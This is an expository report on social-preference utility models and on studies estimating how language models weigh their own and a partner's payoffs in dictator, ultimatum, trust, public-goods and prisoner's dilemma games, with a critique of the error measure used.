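# Do language models act as if they maximise a weighted average of their own and a partner's payoffs? Testing social-preference models of AI behaviour

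## What a social-preference model claims

A social-preference model is a utility function that depends on other people's payoffs as well as the player's own. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and the player takes the option with the highest one. Economists have written social-preference models since the 1970s because people in laboratory experiments give money to strangers and turn money down when the terms seem unfair, which players who wanted only money would not do. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews both the experiments and the functions.

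Language models now play the same games. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT play a set of them and estimated that it plays as if it maximised an even average of its own payoff and its partner's. Whether this formula describes a language model's choices well depends on which choices it rules out, because a formula that fits every possible choice is uninformative.

### The linear model

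Write x for a player's own payoff and y for the partner's. The linear model, which is the one behind the even-average estimate, is

$$U = b\,x + (1-b)\,y$$

The number b is the weight the player puts on its own payoff. At b = 1 the player is selfish. At b = 0.5 it ranks outcomes by the sum of the two payoffs, and at b = 0 it considers only the partner's payoff.

Suppose a player chooses between (50, 50) and (80, 40), with their own payoff listed first. A player with b = 1 scores the options 50 and 80, and a player with b = 0.5 scores them 50 and 60, so both choose the second. A player with b = 0 scores them 50 and 40 and chooses the even split. In general, (80, 40) scores 40 + 40b, which exceeds 50 when b is above 0.25, so choosing it shows only that b is above 0.25. Telling a selfish player (b = 1) from one who maximises the total (b = 0.5) requires choices with other trade-offs.

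The weight b on a player's own payoff is easier to read as an exchange rate. A player with weight b will give up one dollar if the partner gains more than b/(1 − b) dollars. That threshold is one dollar at b = 0.5, a dollar and a half at b = 0.6, and three dollars at b = 0.75. Some papers write the same model as own payoff plus a times the partner's payoff, where a = (1 − b)/b, so a = 1 weights the two payoffs equally. A negative a describes a spiteful player, who will pay to make the partner poorer. Mei and colleagues search for b only between 0 and 1, which excludes spite.

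### Three rival functions

The linear model has an odd feature at b = 0.5. If two people are to share 100 dollars, every division has the same total, so a player with even weights does not care who gets what. A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution", a form that economists borrowed from the theory of production) repairs this by adding curvature:

$$U = \left[\,b\,x^{r} + (1-b)\,y^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

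When r = 1, this is the linear model. When r is below 1, an extra dollar counts for more if it goes to whoever has less. With even weights and r = 1/2, the version that Mei and colleagues fit, keeping all 100 dollars scores 25, keeping 80 scores 45 and keeping 50 scores 50. The even split is now strictly best. As r falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the smaller of the two payoffs, so the player cares only about whoever is worse off.

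Curvature of r = 1/2 is fairly mild, though. With equal weights, the player values (50, 50) at 50 and (80, 40) at about 58, and so still chooses the larger total. The player prefers the even split only when r falls below about −2.25. Curvature also makes the rate of exchange depend on the payoffs, since it is now b/(1 − b) multiplied by (y/x) to the power 1 − r. A b from a CES fit is therefore not the same quantity as a b from a linear fit.

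Andreoni and Miller fitted this function to people in 2002, in dictator games where sending one token cost the giver more or less than the recipient gained. Capraro and colleagues report that 22.7% of the givers were perfectly selfish and 14.2% equalised the payoffs. Another 6.2% behaved as if they weighted both payoffs equally (b = 0.5), giving when it raised the total and otherwise keeping everything. Fitting the remaining 57% required intermediate values. A language model that comes out at b = 0.5 therefore behaves like few of the people in that experiment.

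Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), started from a different puzzle: people share fairly evenly when they bargain in pairs, yet they accept very lopsided outcomes in competitive markets. Their answer was that some people dislike gaps, in either direction, and dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. For two players,

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y-x,\,0) - \beta \max(x-y,\,0)$$

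with β no larger than α, and β at least 0 and below 1. Here α is the cost of each dollar by which the player trails and β the cost of each dollar by which the player leads. At β = 0.5 a player who is ahead is just indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. At β = 1 the player would throw a dollar away merely to narrow the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. In the running example (80, 40) scores 80 − 40β, so it takes a β above 0.75 to choose the even split.

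The inequality-aversion model overlaps with the linear model only when the player is selfish. For a player who is ahead, the utility is (1 − β)x + βy, which is linear with b = 1 − β. For a player who is behind, it is (1 + α)x − αy, so the partner's gain counts against the option. The linear model needs the same weights in both cases, which means α = −β, and the restrictions on the two parameters allow that only when both are zero. For example, a linear player with b = 0.5 would change (50, 50) to (50, 90), because the partner gains 40 and the player loses nothing, but an inequality-averse player with any α above zero would refuse.

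Experiments soon turned up people who accept a wider gap if it makes the total larger, and that is hard to square with a dislike of gaps. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), found their subjects more concerned with raising everyone's payoffs, especially low ones, than with reducing differences. In their model the weight on the other player depends on who is ahead:

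$$U = (1-w)\,x + w\,y, \qquad w = \rho \text{ if } x > y, \quad w = \sigma \text{ if } x < y$$

This is the two-player form. The full model adds a term for reciprocity, because subjects became less willing to sacrifice for people who were themselves unwilling to sacrifice. When ρ = σ, the two-player form is the linear model with b = 1 − ρ, and when both equal one half, it is the even average. When ρ = β and σ = −α, it is Fehr and Schmidt's function. It therefore contains both the linear model and Fehr and Schmidt's function, while CES contains the linear model but not Fehr and Schmidt's function or this two-player form.

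Capraro and colleagues report that in Charness and Rabin's dictator games, narrow self-interest explained 68% of the data, inequality aversion explained 75%, and a positive weight on the partner's payoff, whether the player is ahead or behind, explained 97%. The comparison somewhat favours the last model because it allows a range of parameter values, so it is more likely to be consistent with any given choice than self-interest, which allows only one set of parameter values.

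### The games and their selfish choices

Most of the evidence comes from five games. The amounts below are those that Mei and colleagues used, where they matter.

| Game and role | Rules | Selfish choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | The dictator divides 100 dollars. The recipient has no move. | Keep everything |
| Ultimatum, proposer | The proposer offers a share of 100 dollars. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. | Offer the least that the responder will accept |
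| Ultimatum, responder | The responder accepts or refuses, or names a minimum in advance. | Accept any positive offer |
| Trust, investor | The investor keeps part of 100 dollars and passes on the rest, which triples on the way to the banker. | Pass on nothing, unless enough will come back |
| Trust, banker | The banker returns any part of the tripled sum. | Return nothing |
| Public goods | Each of four players keeps money or pays it into a pool. Every player receives half of the pool's total. | Pay in nothing |
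| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players simultaneously cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. | Defect |

In the public goods game, each dollar a player puts into the pool pays 50 cents to each of the four players, so the contributor loses 50 cents and the other three gain $1.50 in total. The linear model has only one partner payoff, y, so applying it here means defining y as either the sum or the average of the other three players' payoffs. If y is the sum, a player with b = 0.5 contributes everything, because giving up 50 cents raises y by $1.50. If y is the average, the same player is indifferent, because giving up 50 cents raises y by only 50 cents. Any paper that reports a b for this game uses one of these two definitions.

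For the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that mutual cooperation pays 400 each and mutual defection 300 each, while a lone defector gets 700 and the cooperating partner nothing. Cooperating then lowers a player's own payoff by 300 and raises the partner's by 400, whatever the partner does. A linear player therefore cooperates if b, the weight on its own payoff, is below 4/7. When the game runs for a known number of rounds, as in Mei and colleagues' five-round version, the standard argument is that selfish players defect in every round. Nothing can reward cooperation in the last round, so both players defect there. Cooperation in the round before then can't be rewarded either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

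With the payoffs in that dilemma, a linear player can choose without predicting what the partner will do. In other games, the choice depends on beliefs about the partner as well as preferences. The trust game is the clearest example. Suppose an investor passes on all 100 dollars. Two very different utility functions could explain this. The investor may have b = 0.5 and invest because every dollar becomes three, which raises the total by two dollars regardless of who ends up holding it. Or the investor may be entirely selfish and expect the banker to return half of the tripled sum, so that each dollar invested brings back a dollar and a half. A selfish investor will invest everything if the expected return is more than a third of the tripled sum.

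The same difficulty arises with the proposer in the ultimatum game. A selfish proposer who thinks that responders refuse anything under 40 dollars will offer 40. Fehr and Schmidt derive the textbook prediction of an offer at or near zero only by assuming that the responder is also selfish and that the proposer knows it. Studies cited by Capraro and colleagues find that people tend to offer more than they think necessary, so some of the generosity is real, but showing this required separate data on the proposers' beliefs. *Direct Tests*, an experimental study of these utility functions, separates the two kinds of game because beliefs about the other player's actions and intentions can affect play in the ultimatum game but are irrelevant in the dictator game. A one-shot choice to which nobody responds, like the dictator's, is an elicitation task and comes closer to measuring a preference alone.

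Real players' choices are also noisy, so they sometimes take an option with lower utility. Someone who chooses (80, 40) over (50, 50) six times in ten may have a b just above 0.25 and be nearly indifferent, or may have b = 1 and choose carelessly. Anyone fitting these models to data therefore has to estimate both b and precision, which is how closely choices follow utility.

### What "as if" commits anyone to

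Mei and colleagues write that chatbots act "as if" they maximise an average of their own and a partner's payoffs. The claim is that this function predicts the chatbots' choices, whether or not anything inside the system computes it. Their supplement explains why they inferred the objective from behaviour rather than from the training process. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next piece of text, then adjusted it using human rankings of its answers, and neither step defines a payoff function for a dictator game. The researchers also knew of no evidence that anyone had tuned the chatbots for these particular tests.

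Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by whether it produces useful results, not whether its assumptions are realistic. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) offer his argument as one possible defence of experiments on language models.

An as-if model still makes a testable claim, because a model that fits one game can fail in the next. A player might always choose equal shares without averaging anything. In the dictator game, this rule leads to the same choice as a CES function with even weights and r = 1/2. If the player must instead choose between (50, 50) and (80, 40), the function predicts (80, 40), which has the larger total, but the player will take the even split. Mei and colleagues accept this test, since they say their estimate can predict an AI's behaviour in new settings.

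All four functions take only payoffs as inputs, so two situations with the same payoffs should produce the same choice. People break this rule. In an experiment by John List, which Capraro and colleagues describe, the dictator had 10 dollars, the recipient had 5, and the dictator could give the recipient any amount up to 5 dollars. About 70% gave something, with a peak at 2.50. List then added the option of taking one dollar from the recipient. Only 20% took it, but the peak at 2.50 disappeared and the most common choice became giving nothing. It seems that some people prefer giving 2.50 to giving nothing in the first version and prefer the reverse in the second, although both options were available each time. A function of the payoffs alone cannot rank the same two outcomes differently in the two versions.

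Wording has similar effects. People cooperate at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether the experimenter calls it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game", and on whether the buttons read "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or A and B. Capraro and colleagues conclude that economists need utility functions that depend on the language used to describe a choice. The problem may be at least as serious for a language model, which receives the game only as text.

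### A language model as an experimental subject

The experiment begins with a one-paragraph prompt. In their dictator game, Mei and colleagues told the chatbot that it was paired with another player, that it had to decide how to divide 100 dollars, and that the other player would simply receive the result. They then asked for a single choice, with the amount given away in square brackets so that a program could find it. The chatbot also had a separate standing instruction, the default at the time, that it was a helpful assistant. An experimenter can replace that line with a persona, an instruction about what kind of agent to be or what to value.

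A language model does not produce one fixed answer. At each step it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score z, and the software draws the next token at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the sampling temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the answer "50" has a probability of 80% and "30" has 20%. At T = 0.5 the same scores give about 94% and 6%, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most probable answer, "50". Mei and colleagues ran their games at temperature 1, and so did Horton and colleagues in most of theirs. Temperature resembles precision, but the experimenter sets temperature, and it acts on tokens, whereas precision is estimated from finished choices and measures how well a particular utility function accounts for them. A model at temperature zero can give the same answer to a prompt every time and still not follow any utility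 function that anyone has proposed.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so experimenters collect many answers. Mei and colleagues ran each role in separate sessions, 30 by default, and the chatbot carried nothing over from one to the next. In their dictator games, Horton and colleagues collected 100 answers for each combination of game and persona. They point out that without memory, the same subject can meet every version of a question as if for the first time, whereas a person would notice what the experimenter was changing. But 30 answers from one chatbot resemble one person answering 30 times with no memory of the earlier answers, not 30 people. The spread in human data is mostly between people, so, as Mei and colleagues warn, the two distributions measure different things.

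In the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, 1.33% of responses from the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT and 12.67% from the older GPT-3.5 version were invalid. Mei and colleagues excluded these responses and did not draw replacements.

Horton and colleagues consider it almost certain that the Charness and Rabin experiment is in the training data of the models they tested. They answer the worry about memorisation partly by noting that the models' choices differed from those of the human subjects, so the models were not reproducing the published results. This is a reasonable argument against direct copying, but a model could still have absorbed what people write about how one ought to divide money, which would also lead to generous choices. The usual check is to change the numbers and the story, because a memorised answer should then fail.

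Finally, experimenters pay human subjects real money so that the payoffs matter. Mei and colleagues could not pay a chatbot, so they asked how it would behave with fictitious dollars. Economists have traditionally distrusted answers to hypothetical questions and preferred to watch what people do. A language model's choice in these games is itself text about imaginary money, so revealed preference (inferred from choices) is uncomfortably close to stated preference (what the model reports when asked about its values). "Own payoff", the x in every formula above, is here the number that the prompt attaches to the word "you". An experimenter can find out whether the model's choices respond to that number in a regular way, and at what rate the model trades it against the partner's.

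## The estimate from classic games

The claim that ChatGPT gives equal weight to its own payoff and its partner's comes from a study that Mei and colleagues first circulated in 2023 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They tested two March 2023 versions of ChatGPT, one built on GPT-4 and the other on GPT-3.5. They compared ChatGPT's choices with those of 88,595 people who had played the same games between 2015 and 2023 on MobLab, a platform for classroom economics experiments. These players came from 59 countries, and most were college or high school students.

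The chatbots received the same instructions as the human players and took every role in the five games, usually in 30 separate sessions per role. They also played a sixth game that measures attitudes to risk, in which the player opens boxes and loses everything if one contains a bomb. This game has no partner, so it doesn't help estimate b, the weight on one's own payoff.

The Turing test in the paper's title is separate from the estimate of preferences. Mei and colleagues drew one chatbot action and one human action at random and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4 won or tied more often than a randomly drawn person would have, and GPT-3.5 did so less often. The test measures how typical each action is, so a player who always took the most common human action would never lose, even though no group of people behaves so uniformly. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence about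 preferences.

### What the chatbots chose

In every session, GPT-4 gave away exactly 50 of its 100 dollars as dictator and offered exactly 50 as proposer in the ultimatum game. GPT-3.5's amounts varied more, averaging about 35 dollars as dictator and about 45 as proposer. Like people, it was more generous when the partner could refuse. Human dictators gave about 26 dollars on average, and many gave nothing, which neither chatbot ever did.

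As responder, GPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as $1, but in another group of sessions it demanded $50. GPT-3.5 usually set its minimum around $30.

In the trust game, GPT-4 typically invested 50 dollars and never more, whereas a sizeable group of people invested everything. As banker, it received 150 dollars, triple the investor's 50, and usually returned either 100 (the investment plus half the profit) or 75 (half the total). Neither choice gives the players equal totals. The investor still has the 50 dollars they did not invest, so returning 50 would leave each player with 100. GPT-4 seems to have split either the sum named in the prompt or the profit evenly, without counting the money the investor had kept. As banker, it kept about 61 dollars on average, compared with about 91 for people and 37.50 for GPT-3.5.

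In the public goods game, both chatbots most often paid half of their 20 dollars into the pool. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions and GPT-3.5 in 76.7%, compared with 45.1% of people. (The supplement gives slightly different counts for the five-round game: 29 of 30 sessions for GPT-4 and 21 of 30 for GPT-3.5.) When the partner defected in the first round, GPT-4 switched to defection in every session where it had cooperated. But in the third round it cooperated in 25 of 30 sessions, although the partner had defected again.

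Mei and colleagues also calculated what these choices would earn against a randomly drawn human partner. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 would earn about 205 dollars and its partner 531. Two people playing each other would earn 345 each, so GPT-4 raises the total from 690 to 737 but earns about 140 less than a person would. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, GPT-4's even split earns the proposer 46 dollars on average, because about 92% of people accept the offer, while the average human proposer earns 34.

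### How the error measure works

To estimate b, Mei and colleagues calculated how much utility a player whose true weight was b would lose by making the observed choices. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each possible action k, compute the expected payoff to the player and to the partner, with the partner's behaviour drawn at random from the human data.
2. Combine the two payoffs into a utility, U_b(k), using the linear model with weight b.
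3. Find the highest utility that any action could have achieved, U*_b, and compute the proportional shortfall of the action that the player took.
4. Square the shortfall and average it over the set O of actions observed in that game.

As a formula,

$$\text{Error}_b = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{k \in O}\left[1 - \frac{U_b(k)}{U_b^{*}}\right]^2$$

The researchers repeated this for each b from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, averaged the error across games, and chose the b with the smallest average.

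In the prisoner's dilemma, 45.1% of people cooperate, so a player who cooperates can expect about 180 dollars and leaves the partner about 565. A player who defects can expect about 480 and leaves the partner about 165. At b = 0.5, cooperating scores 373 and defecting 323, so cooperation is best and each defection falls short by 13%. The square of that shortfall is 0.018, and GPT-4 defected in only 8% of sessions, so its average error is below 0.002. At b = 1, defection is best and each cooperative choice falls short by 62%, which raises GPT-4's average error to 0.36.

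At b = 0.6, cooperating scores 334 and defecting 354, so the function predicts that the player will defect. GPT-4 cooperated more than nine times in ten, so the function gets nearly every choice wrong, yet the error is only about 0.003, which rounds to zero. The error is this small because it measures the utility that a player gives up, whether or not the function predicted the choice, and squaring shrinks small losses to almost nothing. A low error therefore means that the player did nearly as well as it could have, given that b, not that the function can predict what the player will do.

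The first step also treats the chatbot as if it knew how 88,595 people had played. The measure has no separate term for mistaken beliefs, such as a selfish proposer's overestimate of the chance of refusal, so these beliefs show up as error or as a different b.

### The weight that fits best

Mei and colleagues report that the error is smallest at b = 0.5 for both chatbots and at b = 0.6 for people. Here are their published errors for GPT-4 under the linear model at four values of b.

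| Game and role | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ultimatum, responder | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Trust, investor | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Trust, banker | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
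| Average across games | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The averages are clear evidence that GPT-4 played neither like a purely selfish player nor like one that cared only about its partner. They are much weaker evidence for choosing between b = 0.5 and b = 0.6, because GPT-4's error rounds to 0.03 at both values and GPT-3.5's rounds to 0.05 at both. For people, the error is 0.05 at b = 0.5 and 0.04 at b = 0.6. The main contrast between even-handed chatbots and slightly selfish humans therefore depends on differences in error of about 0.01 or less, with b tested in steps of 0.1. The chatbots' generosity is much easier to see in their raw choices than in these estimates.

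Part of the reason is that in the dictator, banker and public goods roles, every choice has the same utility at b = 0.5, so the error there is zero for any player whatsoever. (In the public goods game this holds because Mei and colleagues use the average payoff of the other three players.)

The ultimatum game is the exception to the even average, with a best fit of b = 1 for both chatbots and for people. This makes sense for the proposer, because an offer of 50 is close to the best a selfish proposer can do when most people accept an even split and many refuse less. GPT-4's error rounds to zero at every value of b from 0.6 up.

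The responder's result is odder, because refusing an offer takes money away from both players and no weight between 0 and 1 can justify that. A responder who demands 50 dollars therefore makes a mistake at every b, but the mistake is smallest at b = 1, because refusing a low offer costs the responder little and the proposer a lot. A responder who turns down 40 dollars does so for a reason that the linear model leaves out, such as a dislike of being behind, so the estimate doesn't show that GPT-4 becomes selfish when it responds to an offer. Mei and colleagues also fitted a logit model of choice to each game, which again gave b = 1 in both ultimatum roles and values between 0.47 and 0.57 in all the others.

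They then repeated the exercise with the CES model at r = 1/2. The change matters most in the dictator game. The best weight for human dictators moves from 0.5 to 0.7, which is consistent with their keeping about three quarters of the money. An even weight still fits GPT-4, as expected, because it split the money equally all 30 times. However, the error rounds to zero for any weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

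When errors are averaged across games, the CES model makes the chatbot estimate less precise. GPT-4's error is 0.03 at b = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the human error is still lowest at b = 0.6. Mei and colleagues say that the human curve shifts towards more selfish weights under this model, which is true of the dictator game but hard to see in the average.

### Wording and earlier roles

Mei and colleagues changed the prompt in several ways without changing the payoffs. If the chatbots' choices depended only on a fixed function of the payoffs, none of these changes would have affected them. Both chatbots' choices did change, though in different cases.

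GPT-3.5's gifts as dictator varied readily with the prompt. When it was asked to explain its choice, its average gift rose from $35 to $46 and its most common gift from $30 to $50. When it was told that a game host was present, the average rose to $42. It also gave more when assigned the persona of a journalist, a public relations specialist or an investment fund manager, and less as a mathematician. None of these changes affected GPT-4, which still gave $50.

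GPT-4's answers as responder were much less stable. As a mathematician, it accepted one dollar in most sessions. As a legislator, it asked for 50 in most sessions, although this shift was not statistically significant according to the supplement. It also demanded more when the prompt gave the proposer's gender, whichever gender that was. Its responder answers already fell into two groups under the default prompt, so small changes in wording may move them from one group to the other. The dictator game, where GPT-4 looks perfectly consistent, may be a poor test for this kind of instability because an even split of 100 dollars is such an obvious answer.

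Mei and colleagues also had the chatbots play both roles of a game in one session. GPT-4 asked for less as responder after it had made an offer as proposer. Its median minimum fell to 15 dollars, and the cluster of answers at 50 dollars shifted towards 20. GPT-3.5 made higher offers after it had been a responder. In the trust game, both chatbots invested more after playing the banker and returned more after playing the investor. People also change their play after taking the other role, and Mei and colleagues describe the chatbots as behaving as if they had learned from experience. A simpler explanation is that the earlier exchange was still in the prompt, so the chatbot was responding to different text. Mei and colleagues call this part of their work "far from systematic", and with about 30 sessions in each condition, it is better evidence that prompts matter than of how much they matter.

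### Five chatbot families in 2024

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the result was peculiar to ChatGPT. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, the group, which included all four of the original researchers, put the same prompts to models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. They collected 50 valid answers per game from each model and used the same human data and error measure. These are the results for each company's leading model at the time, with the errors from the linear model.

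| Player | Error at b = 0.5 | Error at b = 0.6 | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.04 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.04 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 100% |
| People | 0.05 | 0.04 | 45% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that b = 0.5 fits all five chatbots best under both the linear and the CES model. Under the linear model, however, their reported errors have a clear minimum at 0.5 only for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. For the other three, the errors at 0.5 and 0.6 are tied. Under the CES model, Llama's error is lowest at 0.6. Still, the broad pattern held across companies. Every chatbot cooperated more than people did, most split the money evenly in the dictator game, and the errors were several times larger at b = 0 and b = 1 than in the middle.

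The chatbots were less alike than their estimates suggest. Gemini 1.5 Pro often split the money evenly as dictator, but as proposer in the ultimatum game it frequently offered between 90 and 99 dollars. Llama 3.1 required at least 50 dollars as responder. Gemini's behaviour is compatible with the linear model at b = 0.5, but not with the CES model with even weights. Under the linear model, a proposer with that weight cares only about getting the offer accepted, and an offer of 95 dollars is at least as likely to be accepted as one of 50.

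Xie and colleagues also measured how much each player's error curve differed between games. If one value of b described a player in every game, the curves would be fairly similar. For the linear model, the average difference was 0.114 for people, 0.143 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.108 for Mistral Large 2, the only chatbot more consistent than the human data. This is a weak result for the chatbots because the human figure pools tens of thousands of people with different preferences, while each chatbot is a single system.

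The same study found differences between models from the same company. The answers of a GPT-4 version from January 2024 varied less than those of older versions, and as responder it came closer to the selfish choice. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was more conservative than the 70-billion version in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. So even in 2024 it was risky to assume that all of a company's models put the same weight on the partner's payoff.

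### Models from 2025 and 2026

Three studies from 2026 report offers and cooperation rates for newer models, which can be compared with the earlier findings without refitting b. The new results best support the earlier finding that models are sensitive to wording. They don't support the finding that models are generous across the board, since some newer models cooperate at least as much as GPT-4 did and others hardly cooperate at all.

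In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game with sums from $10 to $10,000. The prompts varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or another AI. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the money on average and would accept as little as about 0.2%. Gemma 3 offered 23%, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 33%, and Llama 3.3 70B 44%. Two small, older models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, offered 62% and 68%. Language models in general evidently do not make the unanimous 50–50 offer that GPT-4 made in 2023.

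Offers varied widely around these averages. With 10 dollars at stake, Llama 3.3 offered roughly 90% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, Gemma offered a larger one, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed. Neither the linear nor the CES model can explain an effect of scale, since multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the ranking of the options. Beliefs might explain some of the effect, because a proposer could reasonably think that people are less likely to refuse 1,000 dollars than 1 dollar.

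Beliefs about the partner may also explain some of the generosity. The models had to give a reason with each offer, and Araujo and Uhlig found that the most generous offers usually came with an argument about avoiding refusal. In the revised abstract, they make the stronger claim that the altruistic offers reflect acceptance risk. If so, a model that gives away 90% of the money need not put much weight on the partner's payoff; it may just be very bad at judging what the partner will accept. However, the evidence for this is the models' stated reasons, which Araujo and Uhlig warn do not show how a model arrived at its offer.

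They also calculate that every model gives up a large part of what a proposer could have earned. This is weaker evidence of altruism than it sounds, because a proposer can lose payoff by offering too little as well as too much. The calculation assumes that people refuse anything under 25% and that an AI responder refuses anything under the model's own average minimum. When GPT-5 mini advised a person facing another AI, it offered about 1% on average but lost about 96% of the attainable payoff. Most of those offers must have fallen just below the minimum, which was itself under 1%.

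*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) provides the best comparison for larger models. It tested ten models with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The prompt is far from neutral, because it tells the model to answer as if it were human and explains, as an earlier experiment in India did, that the lowest offer earns the proposer the most if the responder wants money. People who read similar instructions in that experiment offered 19% on average, well below the usual 40%. GPT-5.1 (45%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (38%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37%) were considerably more generous than those people, while Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20% and DeepSeek-R1 only 4%. DeepSeek-R1 also gave almost nothing as dictator, as a selfish player would.

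The older models in the same study provide a check on the original result. GPT-4, which had offered exactly half in every one of Mei and colleagues' sessions, offered 23% here. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which often offered more than 90 dollars out of 100 in Xie and colleagues' study, offered 2%. The versions may not have been identical, but an update seems unlikely to explain a change of that size. The prompt is the more likely cause. If so, an estimate of b from one wording of the ultimatum game can be badly wrong for another.

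Polachek and colleagues also report that five of the ten models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers, the opposite of what people usually do. No social-preference model easily explains this pattern, because the chance of a refusal gives any proposer an extra reason to offer more, whatever weight the partner gets. Polachek and colleagues attribute the pattern to a failure of strategic reasoning. The prompt could also be the cause again, because the ultimatum instructions contain a longer argument for a low offer than the dictator instructions do.

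Cooperation rates have diverged even more across models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against each other and against fixed strategies. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates cover whole games, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4's first-round rate of 91.7%. Affonso does give first-round rates for some models. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99 to 100% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 87%, while GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% in every round.

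GPT-5 Nano is a clear counterexample to the even average. In this version, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets nothing. If the partner cooperates, a player who also cooperates gives up 2 points and gives the partner 3, so a linear player cooperates if b is below 0.6. If the partner defects, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the partner 4, so the threshold rises to 0.8. A player with b = 0.5 would therefore cooperate in every round, whatever it expected its partner to do. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, and careless choice can't explain that, since a careless player would cooperate much more often than one time in forty.

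High first-round cooperation is harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when the partner could no longer respond. A player with even weights would have cooperated in the last round too, so Gemini's early cooperation looks more like an attempt to secure the partner's future cooperation than concern for the partner's payoff. The two Claude models still cooperated in about 57% of final rounds. Mei and colleagues fitted b to the first round of a five-round game, where a player who cares about the partner's payoff and one who only wants the partner's future cooperation make the same choice.

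## What the classic games cannot tell apart

Mei and colleagues estimated b, the weight on a player's own payoff, with a squared-error measure and with a logit model. The hand calculations below show that both methods can give a b near 0.5 for players who behave very differently. The calculations are original to this report unless a source is named, and they use only the formulas, payoffs and choices that Mei and colleagues published.

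### Games with a fixed total

Suppose a dictator gives away x of the 100 dollars. The linear model scores the result as

$$U = b(100-x) + (1-b)x = 100b + (1-2b)x$$

If b is below 0.5, every dollar given away raises the score, so the best gift is 100. If b is above 0.5, the best gift is 0. At exactly 0.5, the second term disappears and every gift scores 50. The linear model therefore never makes a gift between 0 and 100 the single best choice.

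At b = 0.5, every gift achieves the best available score, so the error is always zero. The published errors at 0.5 are 0.00 for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and people, although their gifts differed widely. A dictator who chose gifts at random would also have zero error. One who always kept all the money would have zero error at every b from 0.5 to 1, so even completely selfish play would not be evidence against equal weighting.

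The banker in the trust game has the same problem. When the investor has passed on 50 dollars and kept 50, the banker holds 150 and returns r, which leaves the banker with 150 − r and the investor with 50 + r. The score is

$$U = 50 + 100b + (1-2b)r$$

which is 100 at b = 0.5 whatever the banker returns. The total is also fixed in the public goods game when the partner's payoff is the average of the other three players'. Mei and colleagues' payoff table shows this directly: the player's own payoff and the average partner's payoff add up to about $18.08 for people and for both chatbots, although they contributed different amounts.

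Three of the seven roles therefore contribute an error of zero at b = 0.5 however anyone plays, which pulls the overall minimum towards 0.5. Averaging the published errors over the other four roles (both ultimatum roles, the trust investor and the prisoner's dilemma) gives a rough estimate of this effect.

| Player | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.073 |
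| GPT-3.5 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| People | 0.138 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

The published errors have only two decimal places, so differences below about 0.01 are not meaningful here. Weights of 0.5 and 0.6 still fit GPT-4 equally well, but 0.5 now fits both GPT-3.5 and people worse than 0.6 does. The already small contrast between even-handed chatbots and slightly selfish humans mostly disappears.

The fixed-total roles are strong evidence against pure selfishness, since GPT-4's gift of 50 produces an error of 0.25 at b = 1. But they can't support 0.5 over neighbouring weights, because 0.5 is the only weight at which the model is consistent with every choice.

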